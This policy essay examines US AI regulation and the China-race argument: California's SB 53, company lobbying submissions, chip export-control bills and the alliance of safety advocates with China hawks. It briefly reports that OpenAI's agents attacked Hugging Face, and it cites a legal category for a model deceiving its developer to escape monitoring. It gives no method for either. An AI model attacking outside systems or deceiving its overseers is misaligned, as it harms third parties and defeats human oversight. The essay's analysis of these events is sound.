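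SB 53 has not scared investors away from the companies it covers. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, has since raised $65 billion in a single funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Investors might have put in more without the law, but it mainly requires documents, so it is unlikely to have made much difference.

Californian developers have kept releasing models under SB 53. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic held back Mythos for several months, but SB 53 contains no waiting period that would have required it to. In April, three months after the law took effect, CAISI still put the Chinese developer DeepSeek about eight months behind. That estimate came too early to show much of the law's effect, and no measurement of the U.S. lead is precise enough to detect a delay of a few days.

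Published safety frameworks are weak evidence that SB 53 burdens developers, because several of the largest had them before it became law. But a company that ignores its own framework now risks a fine. The state's first yearly summary of incident reports is due from January 2027, and it will not name the companies.

The summary may leave out some of the events people most want to know about. Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face caused none of these, as far as anyone has reported. But the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, so a lawyer could argue that the attack qualified.

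### Why SB 53 cannot vindicate SB 1047

If no company ever leaves California because of SB 53, that would refute the claim that any state law on frontier models drives companies away, but companies might still have left under SB 1047. That bill could have stopped a release and, for a billion-dollar model, allowed a first fine a hundred times larger than SB 53 allows.

Legislators also removed the parts of SB 53 that opponents feared most, leaving the part least likely to slow anyone down. Opponents can reasonably claim some credit for the harmless result. A bad result would have been more informative, because companies that fled a law this mild would almost certainly have fled a stricter one.

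After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tightened security around the training and testing of its models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company described "great cost and delays to frontier research" and said the new safeguards used a meaningful amount of computing power. OpenAI did not say how long the delays were. Still, its experience is some evidence for the drag premise for a law that required such safeguards, even if the premise is false for SB 53.

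### Stricter bills and OpenAI's change of sides

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers had to report incidents within 72 hours and faced fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A model acting without a user's request could count as an incident if this was clear evidence of increased risk. The Hugging Face attack would have fitted that definition more easily than California's.

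Illinois's SB 315, which kept the outside checks that New York dropped, may provide better evidence than California's law about whether audits delay developers.

California legislators took up audits again in 2026. According to Nair (2026), SB 813 would require independent assessments of AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for the auditors. OpenAI endorsed both bills on September 9, while they awaited Newsom's decision. In August it had asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before.

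The change has an obvious commercial explanation. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff, technology and review committees would slow development and could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. He also thought the safeguards might be necessary. OpenAI was already paying for stronger security, so a law requiring it would raise OpenAI's costs less than its rivals'.

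The reasons Quiroz-Gutierrez reports for OpenAI's new position are about safety and security across the industry, not China. Yet Lehane's 2025 argument applies more strongly to the rules OpenAI now wants than to those it lobbied against, because the new rules would take more time and California still could not apply them to Chinese developers. OpenAI could answer that the Hugging Face attack showed the danger was greater than it had thought. That would be a good reason to accept some delay, but OpenAI would have to give up the idea that a burden on American developers is enough reason to reject a safety rule.

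## What AI companies have told governments about China

Five months before Chris Lehane told Governor Newsom that state rules would help Chinese companies, he signed a longer document making the same case to the White House. The Trump administration had asked the public for proposals for its AI Action Plan and received 8,755 comments by the March 2025 deadline, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The leading developers answered the same question within days of one another, so it is easy to compare what each wanted and how it used China to support the request.

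### The submissions of March 2025

OpenAI (2025) wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and listed four Chinese advantages. It said China could marshal money, data and energy by command, and could push its AI on countries that needed its infrastructure loans. China would also gain from American state AI laws, which are easier to enforce against American companies, and from Western copyright rules that Chinese developers would ignore.

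OpenAI therefore proposed that companies share information with the federal government and let it test their models "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, they would get relief from the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures, including protection from laws like SB 1047. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override the states.

Google submitted a 12-page paper on the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google submits AI policy suggestions to the White House* (2025). Google also wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws, as Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported, but it relied less on arguments about China. Maginative's *Google Pushes for Pro-Innovation AI Policy* contrasts Google's emphasis on economic growth with OpenAI's description of a geopolitical battle.

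Anthropic (2025) had written a week earlier with six recommendations, led by tighter chip controls and government testing of models for national security risks (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*).

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Set on overtaking America, helped by American state laws | Less prominent than economic growth | Building powerful AI that chip controls can slow |
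| State AI laws | Federal protection from them | Federal preemption | Not a main request |
| Copyright | Keep training on copyrighted work legal | Keep data available for "fair learning" | Not a main request |
| Chips | Strict controls on China, looser ones for allies | Controls that leave room for sales abroad | Tighter controls, including on a chip Nvidia made for China |
| Energy | Faster permits and exemptions from environmental review | Reforms to meet rising demand | 50 more gigawatts for AI by 2027 |
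| Testing and standards | Voluntary testing with the government | American leadership in international standards bodies | Government able to test any powerful model, with a duty to test if evidence shows critical risks |

All three companies wanted more electricity. Anthropic expected training a single frontier model to require about five gigawatts by 2027 and warned that a shortage could force developers to move abroad, where rivals might steal their models. This warning bears more directly on the American lead than the predictions that companies would leave California for Texas. In October, OpenAI (2025) told the same White House office that electricity was a "strategic asset" behind America's advantage in AI.

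OpenAI and Anthropic drew different lessons from R1, the model DeepSeek released in January 2025. OpenAI saw it as a sign that the American lead was narrowing, and therefore as a reason to reduce the legal burdens on American developers. Anthropic had found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user's intent was plainly malicious. It did not consider R1 dangerous, but it concluded that the government had to be able to test later models quickly. Both companies may have been right about R1, since a model can be nearly as capable as the leading ones and still have weak safeguards.

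OpenAI's strongest claim concerned copyright. It wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on everything while American companies lost their "fair use" right to learn from copyrighted work. Without that right, American developers would have to pay for copyrighted works and do without those whose owners refused. The damage to the American lead would depend on the price and on how many owners refused, and OpenAI estimated neither. It also left out America's large advantage in chips, which a copyright ruling would not affect.

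### Altman's testimony

Sam Altman asked Congress for very different things in 2023 and 2025. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw those licences. Two years later he testified at Senator Cruz's hearing on winning the AI race, where both Cruz and the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, spoke of beating China. Altman asked there for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", as Abiri quotes him. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because an agency that can refuse a licence can slow a company down.

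Altman had been worried about China long before he proposed licensing, though DeepSeek's progress between the two hearings might explain the change. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch".

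OpenAI changed course again in September 2026, when it called for mandatory national safety rules. Its own agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, which is a more likely reason for the change than a more secure American lead. Chinese developers were still only months behind, so the lead cannot explain it.

### Anthropic's case for rules at home

Anthropic uses competition with China to argue for some domestic rules. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic welcomed much of it but called strict export controls and transparency standards for developers "crucial next steps for securing American AI leadership".

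In its *2028* paper of May 2026, Anthropic argues that if Chinese developers are close behind, companies will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A longer lead, it says, would relieve that pressure. Anthropic asks the US government to stop chip smuggling and China's use of foreign data centres, deter distillation, and promote exports of American AI. None of these measures would impose new safety requirements on American developers.

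The argument is sound within its limits, but a government with room to regulate may still choose not to. Trump, for example, has treated America's lead as a reason not to slow down.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also published in 2026, Amodei proposed more than transparency. Outside testers would examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government could then block or reverse a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. Amodei had considered such rules premature in 2024, but now thought the dangers were clear enough to justify them.

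In the same essay he asks democracies to share chips with one another and deny them to their adversaries. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Few opponents of regulation argue so strongly that leading in AI matters. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser in a White House that wants lighter rules, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". How much someone values the lead is therefore a poor guide to their view of safety laws.

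Amodei does not estimate how much of the lead his tests would use up. He says rules would burden industry less if allied countries coordinated them, so that one set of tests could satisfy several governments. Coordination would reduce duplicated work, but a developer would still have to wait for the first set of results.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published an essay, *The future is for everyone*, in August 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote his call for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Amodei could endorse slowing rivals, and Nvidia could endorse accelerating American innovation. The phrase could cover cutting regulation, building power plants and restricting chip sales, so a legislator would have to know which actions Zuckerberg meant.

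### Selling chips to China or withholding them

Nvidia and Anthropic agree that America should lead in AI but disagree about whether China should have American chips. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", according to Transformer. David Sacks has made the argument more fully, saying that the United States is better off if Chinese AI runs on American chips than if China has a reason to make its own. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also opposed stronger controls.

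Anthropic replies that China cannot make enough chips for itself and will not be able to soon. Its *2028* paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It adds that Beijing was already spending heavily on a domestic chip industry before export controls began, so selling American chips to China would not persuade it to stop.

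The Institute for Progress, a think tank that does not sell chips or models, describes Chinese output similarly. In figures that the Hudson Institute cites, it expects American production in 2026 to equal about 6.9 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, and Huawei's to equal between 62,000 and 160,000.

These figures support Anthropic's account of the present better than its forecast. Phenomenal World (2025), a publication on political economy, says the controls are at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have held it back. If they encouraged it, withholding chips could weaken China now but strengthen it later.

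A made-up example shows how much the timing matters. Suppose Chinese factories produce 10 units of computing power this year, and American companies could sell China another 20 every year. Chinese production would grow by half each year with those sales and double each year without them.

| Year | China's new computing power with American sales | Without American sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 |
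| 2 | 35 | 20 |
| 3 | 42.5 | 40 |
| 4 | about 54 | 80 |

In the example, selling chips gives China more computing power for the first three years, but in the fourth China would have more if America had refused to sell. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, so the early years matter most to it. Jensen Huang, who calls the race infinite, has more reason to care about the later years. But the example assumes that an embargo makes Chinese factories grow faster. If Anthropic is right that an embargo doesn't have this effect, withholding chips is better for the American lead in every year.

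Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of receiving American chips "huge, really huge" and denied that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. The first claim is believable because the company lacks chips. The second deserves more caution because an executive who wants to buy American chips has a reason to say that selling them would not harm America in the long run.

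Nvidia earns money from chip sales, and controls on those sales hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Each company has asked for the policy that suits its business, so one company's self-interest is not a reason to prefer the other's position.

### Research on the industry's rhetoric

*When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, is the most direct study of how companies use the idea of a race with China. It traces that idea from 2017 onwards. One of the four also wrote an article for Transformer, largely based on the paper, that compares what executives said in advertisements, essays and hearings with the policies and contracts they were seeking. The article also follows people who moved between technology companies, research groups and government.

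By one account, American fears grew after China announced in 2017 that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon used those fears to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. The data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir used China to argue for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts.

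The favoured policy changed with the president. Under Biden, a group of researchers, foundations and companies, including Anthropic, thought the first country to reach AGI might dominate the others, and the government restricted chip exports. Under Trump, investors and companies with close ties to the White House have used the rivalry with China to argue for deregulation and for selling American technology widely.

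The Senate removed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, even though its supporters had invoked China. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", but that vote suggests otherwise. Companies that made arguments about China sometimes got what they wanted, though officials may have had other reasons to agree. The clearest successes are in military spending and chip controls, where the policies were aimed at China. Rules for American developers also affect children, workers and voters at home, who have their own representatives in the debate.

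The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, stresses subsidies more than regulation. It argues that merging economic and security goals wins American AI companies the patronage of their own government and potentially of others. OpenAI's 2025 submission fits this description, since the company asked for lighter rules and also for tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees for data centres.

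Critics of the industry have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that has close links to Anthropic and also funded two of the research groups behind Biden-era thinking on chips. The article criticises that network along with the others, which is some evidence that the funding did not dictate its conclusions.

### Election spending

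Companies and investors have also taken the China argument to voters. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose SB 1047 because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive said that uncoordinated state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

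In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). By spring 2026 it had raised over $100 million, according to Transformer, to support candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has set up two super PACs, one for California and one for candidates in other state elections.

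Leading the Future raised enough money to fund the $8 million-a-year compliance team in the earlier example for more than twelve years. Its donors presumably fear something more expensive than paperwork, such as delayed releases, liability or stricter future laws. Anthropic has promised "substantial financial backing" for its own proposals on model testing and job losses, so both sides of the argument over rules now have funding.

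Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but party totals are weak evidence of whether the China message worked, because voters had many other reasons for their choices and a super PAC can support friendly candidates in either party.

### What a company's interest shows

Amadori and colleagues write that many prominent promoters of the race argument stand to gain from it through investments and lighter regulation. This is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since people also invest in what they already believe. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that America had to build far more computing and energy capacity to beat China, and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests in chips, data centres and energy companies. The fund gives him a reason to keep making the argument, but he may have started the fund because he already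 believed it.

OpenAI's statement that China wants to lead by 2030 matches Beijing's published goal for AI in general, but it is misleading about AGI, which OpenAI mentions in the same sentence. The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national plan, does not mention AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Anthropic's claim that China is short of computing power is better supported, because the Institute for Progress reached a similar conclusion by its own estimate.

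A company's statement deserves more weight when it goes against the company's interest. Amodei's proposal to let the government block Anthropic's models partly does so, but the same power would apply to his competitors, and a rich company can afford the tests more easily than a small one.

Developers also have evidence that outsiders lack, such as how long their safety tests take and how often a legal requirement has delayed a model. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI gave figures of this kind when it complained that federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the commercial market. It gave no comparable figure for state AI laws, although it told the White House that those laws could undermine national security.

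## Alliances between AI safety advocates and China hawks

Since 2025, some groups that want stricter rules for American AI developers have campaigned alongside China hawks, people who favour a confrontational policy towards Beijing. Together they mainly campaign for export controls on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills backed by both groups to the annual defence bill.

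### Why they support the same measures

AI safety advocates typically worry that someone, in any country, will misuse a powerful model or lose control of it, while China hawks worry about what Beijing could do with a powerful model that works as intended. Both worries are reasons to keep the best chips out of China. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* also counts protectionists among the supporters of this policy, and notes that people may agree that only a few actors should control powerful AI without agreeing on which ones.

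The table sets out the usual reasons, though individuals in each group differ.

| Measure | What safety advocates want | What China hawks want | Where they part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Fewer developers able to build dangerous models, and more time for safety work | A weaker Chinese army and AI industry | Whether America should ever use the extra time to slow down |
| Location checks on chips | Knowledge of who could train a frontier model | An end to smuggling | Whether to track chips inside the United States too |
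| Protection of model weights | No theft by criminals or any government | No theft by China | Whether American companies may publish powerful models' weights |
| Testing for weapons-related abilities | A way to stop a dangerous release | Early warning of what an enemy could do | What happens when an American model fails |

When safety groups lobby for these measures, they often make the hawks' arguments. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying group, endorsed location checks because smugglers had taken an estimated 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. It said the chips powered missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs. It also promised that the checks would need no kill switch, although a safety advocate might well want a switch that could stop a dangerous training run.

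Testing became common ground in June 2026, when President Trump issued an order asking developers to submit new models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order told security agencies to develop classified benchmarks but left participation voluntary (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Secrecy makes sense for tests that involve weapons, but it also means the public may never learn that a developer released a model after it did badly. A month later, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a framework for testing models before deployment (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

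### From state laws to the GAIN AI Act

Safety advocates first found many of their conservative allies in the fight over state AI laws. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, all opposed preempting those laws without federal safeguards. Heritage warned that the 2025 moratorium would override "legitimate state efforts to curb Big Tech's worst abuses", quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

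Heritage's Autumn Dorsey later used the competition argument to support regulation. In *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Dorsey (2025) wrote that China can compel people to use AI while America has to persuade them. She cited surveys in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI products did more good than harm. Her argument concerns adoption, and most of the dangers she mentions involve children and chatbots. It gives conservatives a reason to want federal standards, but not necessarily audits of frontier models.

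The alliance over chips formed in the autumn of 2025 around the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed as an amendment to the defence bill. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called it "America First, for AI" in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. Banks described it in almost the same way on Bannon's podcast, according to The Washington Post's *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*.

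Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, also backed the GAIN AI Act. It publicised a letter of support from national security experts and former officials (MacKenzie, *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*). In its own *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025), the group argued that chips for China compete with American orders for the same production lines. Nvidia denied this, saying that sales of its weaker H20 chip did not affect its other products. McGrail found the denial hard to believe because the same factories make both.

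If the safety groups were right about the shortage, their bill would have given American developers more chips. That was an odd goal for anyone who thought those developers were moving too fast, and it shows how far the safety groups had adopted the hawks' priorities. InvestingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic also supported the bill, partly because it would have let "trusted" companies ship chips abroad without a licence.

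Nvidia attacked the alliance as well as the bill. It compared the bill to a Biden-era export rule that it said was based on "doomer science fiction". Its campaign portrayed limits written by Republicans as the left-wing paranoia of "A.I. doomers", according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*. Safety groups had lobbied for the bill, but Banks had his own reasons for writing it. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* raised a more substantial objection, that the bill covered older chips that posed no threat to national security.

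David Sacks, who wanted Chinese AI to keep running on American chips, urged senators to drop the bill. The Senate passed it in October 2025, but negotiators removed it from the final defence bill amid White House opposition, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Soon afterwards the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, and Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed a stricter bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act. His committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. According to Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), this version would require the administration to give Congress 30 days' notice before licensing a sale of chips like the H200 to China, and Congress could pass a resolution to block it. The administration would have to refuse licences to sell more powerful chips there.

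The refusals would probably matter more than the notices. The bill copies its review process from a law on arms sales. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval under that law in fifty years, but none has stopped a sale, because a president can veto the resolution.

Conservative groups such as American Compass and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies endorsed the bill. Amodei compared selling the chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". On the other side, Sacks endorsed a post that called the bill an assault on presidential authority. About a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill within two days in very similar words, and two of them made the same typo. Laura Loomer, one of the dozen, called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight". Mast blamed Nvidia for the campaign, but nobody has publicly established who organised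 it.

Each side accused the other of helping China, so the accusation did not help members of Congress decide how to vote. They had to judge whether selling chips to China makes it stronger or keeps it dependent on American suppliers.

### The defence bill of 2026

In August 2026, three conservative groups (Heritage Action, American Compass and the Foundation for American Innovation) asked House Republican leaders to include the AI OVERWATCH Act and two related bills in the next defence bill (The Daily Signal, *Heritage Action Joins Letter Urging AI Protections Against China*, 2026). Semafor reported that the White House still opposed the bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the same three bills, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*.

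A scandal at Nvidia then changed the politics. In late October, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. She was close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Beijing called the allegation unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), and Huang said he had never believed she was a spy. On December 1, he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

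Leaders of both parties had come out for chip limits by then. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed from negotiators on December 3, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Leaders had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. As Eastland describes the three bills:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200. It also aims to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad.
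- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent overseas.
- **The MATCH Act** would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China and, after a period of negotiation, extend American controls to their companies. Negotiators replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission.

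Accounts differ on how long the Blackwell ban would last. Lau and colleagues describe a revised bill in circulation as a permanent ban, while Eastland reports at least 18 months. An 18-month ban would end in mid-2028, and Anthropic expects AI to become transformative by that year.

Industry's technical objection had also weakened. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called chip-security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but days before Scott's approval, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use software that can locate its chips. The administration had also softened its position. The White House added remote-access provisions to Mast's bill, though it had not endorsed the package.

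None of the three bills requires an American developer to test a model or report an incident. The alliance has come close to winning limits on China's access to chips, but it has not come close to winning domestic safety rules.

### How chip limits could make room for safety

Safety advocates have a strategic reason to join China hawks in supporting chip limits. If the limits lengthen the American lead, the country can adopt a safety rule that gives up some of that lead and still stay ahead.

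The possible gain from chip policy is large compared with the cost of most safety rules. According to figures from *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, summarised in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, America's advantage in computing power could range from 1.7-fold to 30-fold depending on chip policy, while safety rules would add at most 1 or 2 percent to training costs. *Contra Scott* accepts most of these points but disputes the conclusion that safety rules would not make America lose the race.

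Based on the Institute for Progress's figures, each doubling of computing power equals a little over three months of lead. The table uses that rate to convert these advantages into time.

| Change in computing power | Rough effect on the lead |
|---|---|
| American advantage of 30 times | Lead of 16 months |
| American advantage of 1.7 times | Lead of two and a half months |
| 2 percent less for American developers | Loss of about 3 days |

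These figures leave out distillation, which would shorten both leads. They also show that the strategic case is unnecessary for a modest rule, because a country can absorb a three-day delay without an export ban. The case matters for rules that would cause months of delay, such as the waiting period Amodei proposed in November.

Suppose America leads China by eight months, chip limits add three months to that lead, and a safety rule subtracts two. America would then have the safety rule and a nine-month lead. This works only if the limits reduce the computing power that Chinese developers use, including power from smuggled and rented chips. The Commerce Department did not act against a major rental loophole until November 2026.

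A lack of computing power also has to be what holds those developers back. Khawam reports that Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years at no more than 20 percent, mainly because of the chip shortage. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI. Distillation is one reason to think so. The gain also has to last until the safety rule takes effect, and whether it does depends on how quickly China learns to make its own chips.

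The least certain condition is that Congress passes the safety rule, because a hawk in the example may prefer to keep the whole eleven-month lead. The January version of the AI OVERWATCH Act called for an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", the administration's plan for staying ahead of China, but not for a plan to use the lead for safety.

### Objections to the alliance

Some people who care about AI safety doubt that export controls on chips help. *alesziegler's quick takes*, a post on a forum where many safety researchers write, calls the arguments that looser controls are very bad for humanity unconvincing, but stresses that this view is uncertain. Other safety advocates reject an alliance with China hawks because they see export controls as a hostile act that speeds up the race they want to prevent.

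They have reason to worry about the effect on domestic debates. A safety group that tells Congress a Chinese lead would be terrible defends the prize premise, and opponents of safety rules can quote it. Transformer describes how technology companies have used the same race story to promote both export controls and deregulation. Supporters of the alliance can answer that politicians feared China long before safety groups lobbied on chips, and that chip limits let politicians act on that fear without deregulating. I think that answer is fair but incomplete, and it is stronger when safety groups also explain why they want rules at home. The endorsement of location checks did not include that explanation.

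The alliance may also make an agreement with Beijing harder to reach, which matters most to groups such as Pause AI that want a treaty China would sign too. China has repeatedly denounced the three bills as an attempt to weaponize trade and technology. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI development by restricting hardware, and partly to the choice of China as the main target. Chinese officials could therefore easily see a safety argument as a pretext for targeting China.

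Supporters can point out that the two governments agreed in September 2026 on a hotline for AI incidents, when many controls were in force. They can also argue that a chip shortage gives Beijing a reason to bargain. But the defence bill would weaken that argument. The Business Times expects the new laws to stop a future president from trading controls away, which would make the controls of little use in a negotiation.

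Nvidia's main objection is that controls push China towards its own chips. A former congressman supports this objection with a historical example in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

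The satellite precedent is a serious warning, but AI chips are harder to replace because American, Japanese and Dutch companies dominate the equipment that makes them. The MATCH Act is meant to protect that advantage, but pressuring allied companies also gives them a reason to avoid American parts. Huawei's growth is weak evidence that selling chips to China would have held the company back. Washington had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped, and Beijing had told companies to pause their orders.

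Finally, the alliance may break up when a rule would slow American companies. A partial test came in June 2026, when the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and policy experts warned that improvising restrictions this way could undermine American leadership. The government lifted the controls by the end of the month. The episode shows how quickly a restriction on an American developer can meet resistance, though a law with clear criteria might meet less.

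Safety advocates can work with different partners on different bills. In September 2026, ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked for immediate legislation on AI oversight, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Mast, who had led the fight over chips in the House, was not among them. Hawley comes closer to combining AI safety with hawkishness on China, since he opposed preemption and opened an investigation of OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. More than two dozen House members, still far short of the majority needed to pass a law on audits, have since joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which aims to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

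## The turn from safety to growth in allied countries since 2024

Britain, Canada and Australia have no lead over China to protect, so opponents of AI rules there warn that the rules could drive away investors and the companies behind the most widely used models. In their argument, the country that would gain is often the United States.

For a country without a lead in AI, the argument rests on different premises. The country is competing for a share of the growth from AI and early access to the best models. A safety rule can deprive it of both without slowing any developer, because a company can withhold a new model from one country and release it everywhere else.

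A company's threat to leave over AI rules is more credible in a small market. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) warn in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, that companies might leave Britain if it imposed requirements they did not already meet. They think companies are more likely to adopt European Union rules worldwide than British ones, because the EU's market is larger.

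Even in Britain, though, a developer has little reason to leave over a rule that is cheap to follow. A company with $65 billion in revenue, 1 percent of it from Britain, would give up $650 million a year to avoid paying for the $8 million compliance team in the earlier example. Leaving makes more sense if the rule would delay a model or force the company to redesign it.

In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) cites research which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. She attributes the delays and withheld releases to regulation, but Britain's 7 percent cannot be due to a law specifically for frontier models, because Britain has none. The four-point difference between Britain and the EU is a better, though still rough, measure of how much the EU's extra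 rules limit access.

A trailing country's rules may also prevent less harm, because most of the dangerous models are built elsewhere. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, British ministers used this argument against a proposed "kill switch" for AI, saying that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them abroad. That is true, but a domestic rule could still keep an unsafe model out of British hospitals and power stations.

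Ritchie and his co-authors also point out that most of the economic gain from AI probably comes from using it. A country with few frontier developers therefore has little to lose from strict rules on them, as long as they keep selling there.

### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China and the United States were among the 29 signatories of a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, including cyberattacks and biological dangers. China hawks in the governing Conservative Party had opposed inviting Beijing, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. Britain also turned its AI taskforce into the world's first state AI safety institute, with £100 million in funding.

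The summit produced no binding rules, and Sunak did not want any yet. He had said shortly before that Britain would not "rush to regulate". In March 2023, his government had called specific rules for the models behind chatbots premature, saying they might stifle innovation. So growth was already a British priority before 2024.

France hosted the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, and called it the AI Action Summit. The organisers hoped to attract investment and make Europe a credible contender in an industry shaped by American and Chinese competition, according to the Associated Press's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

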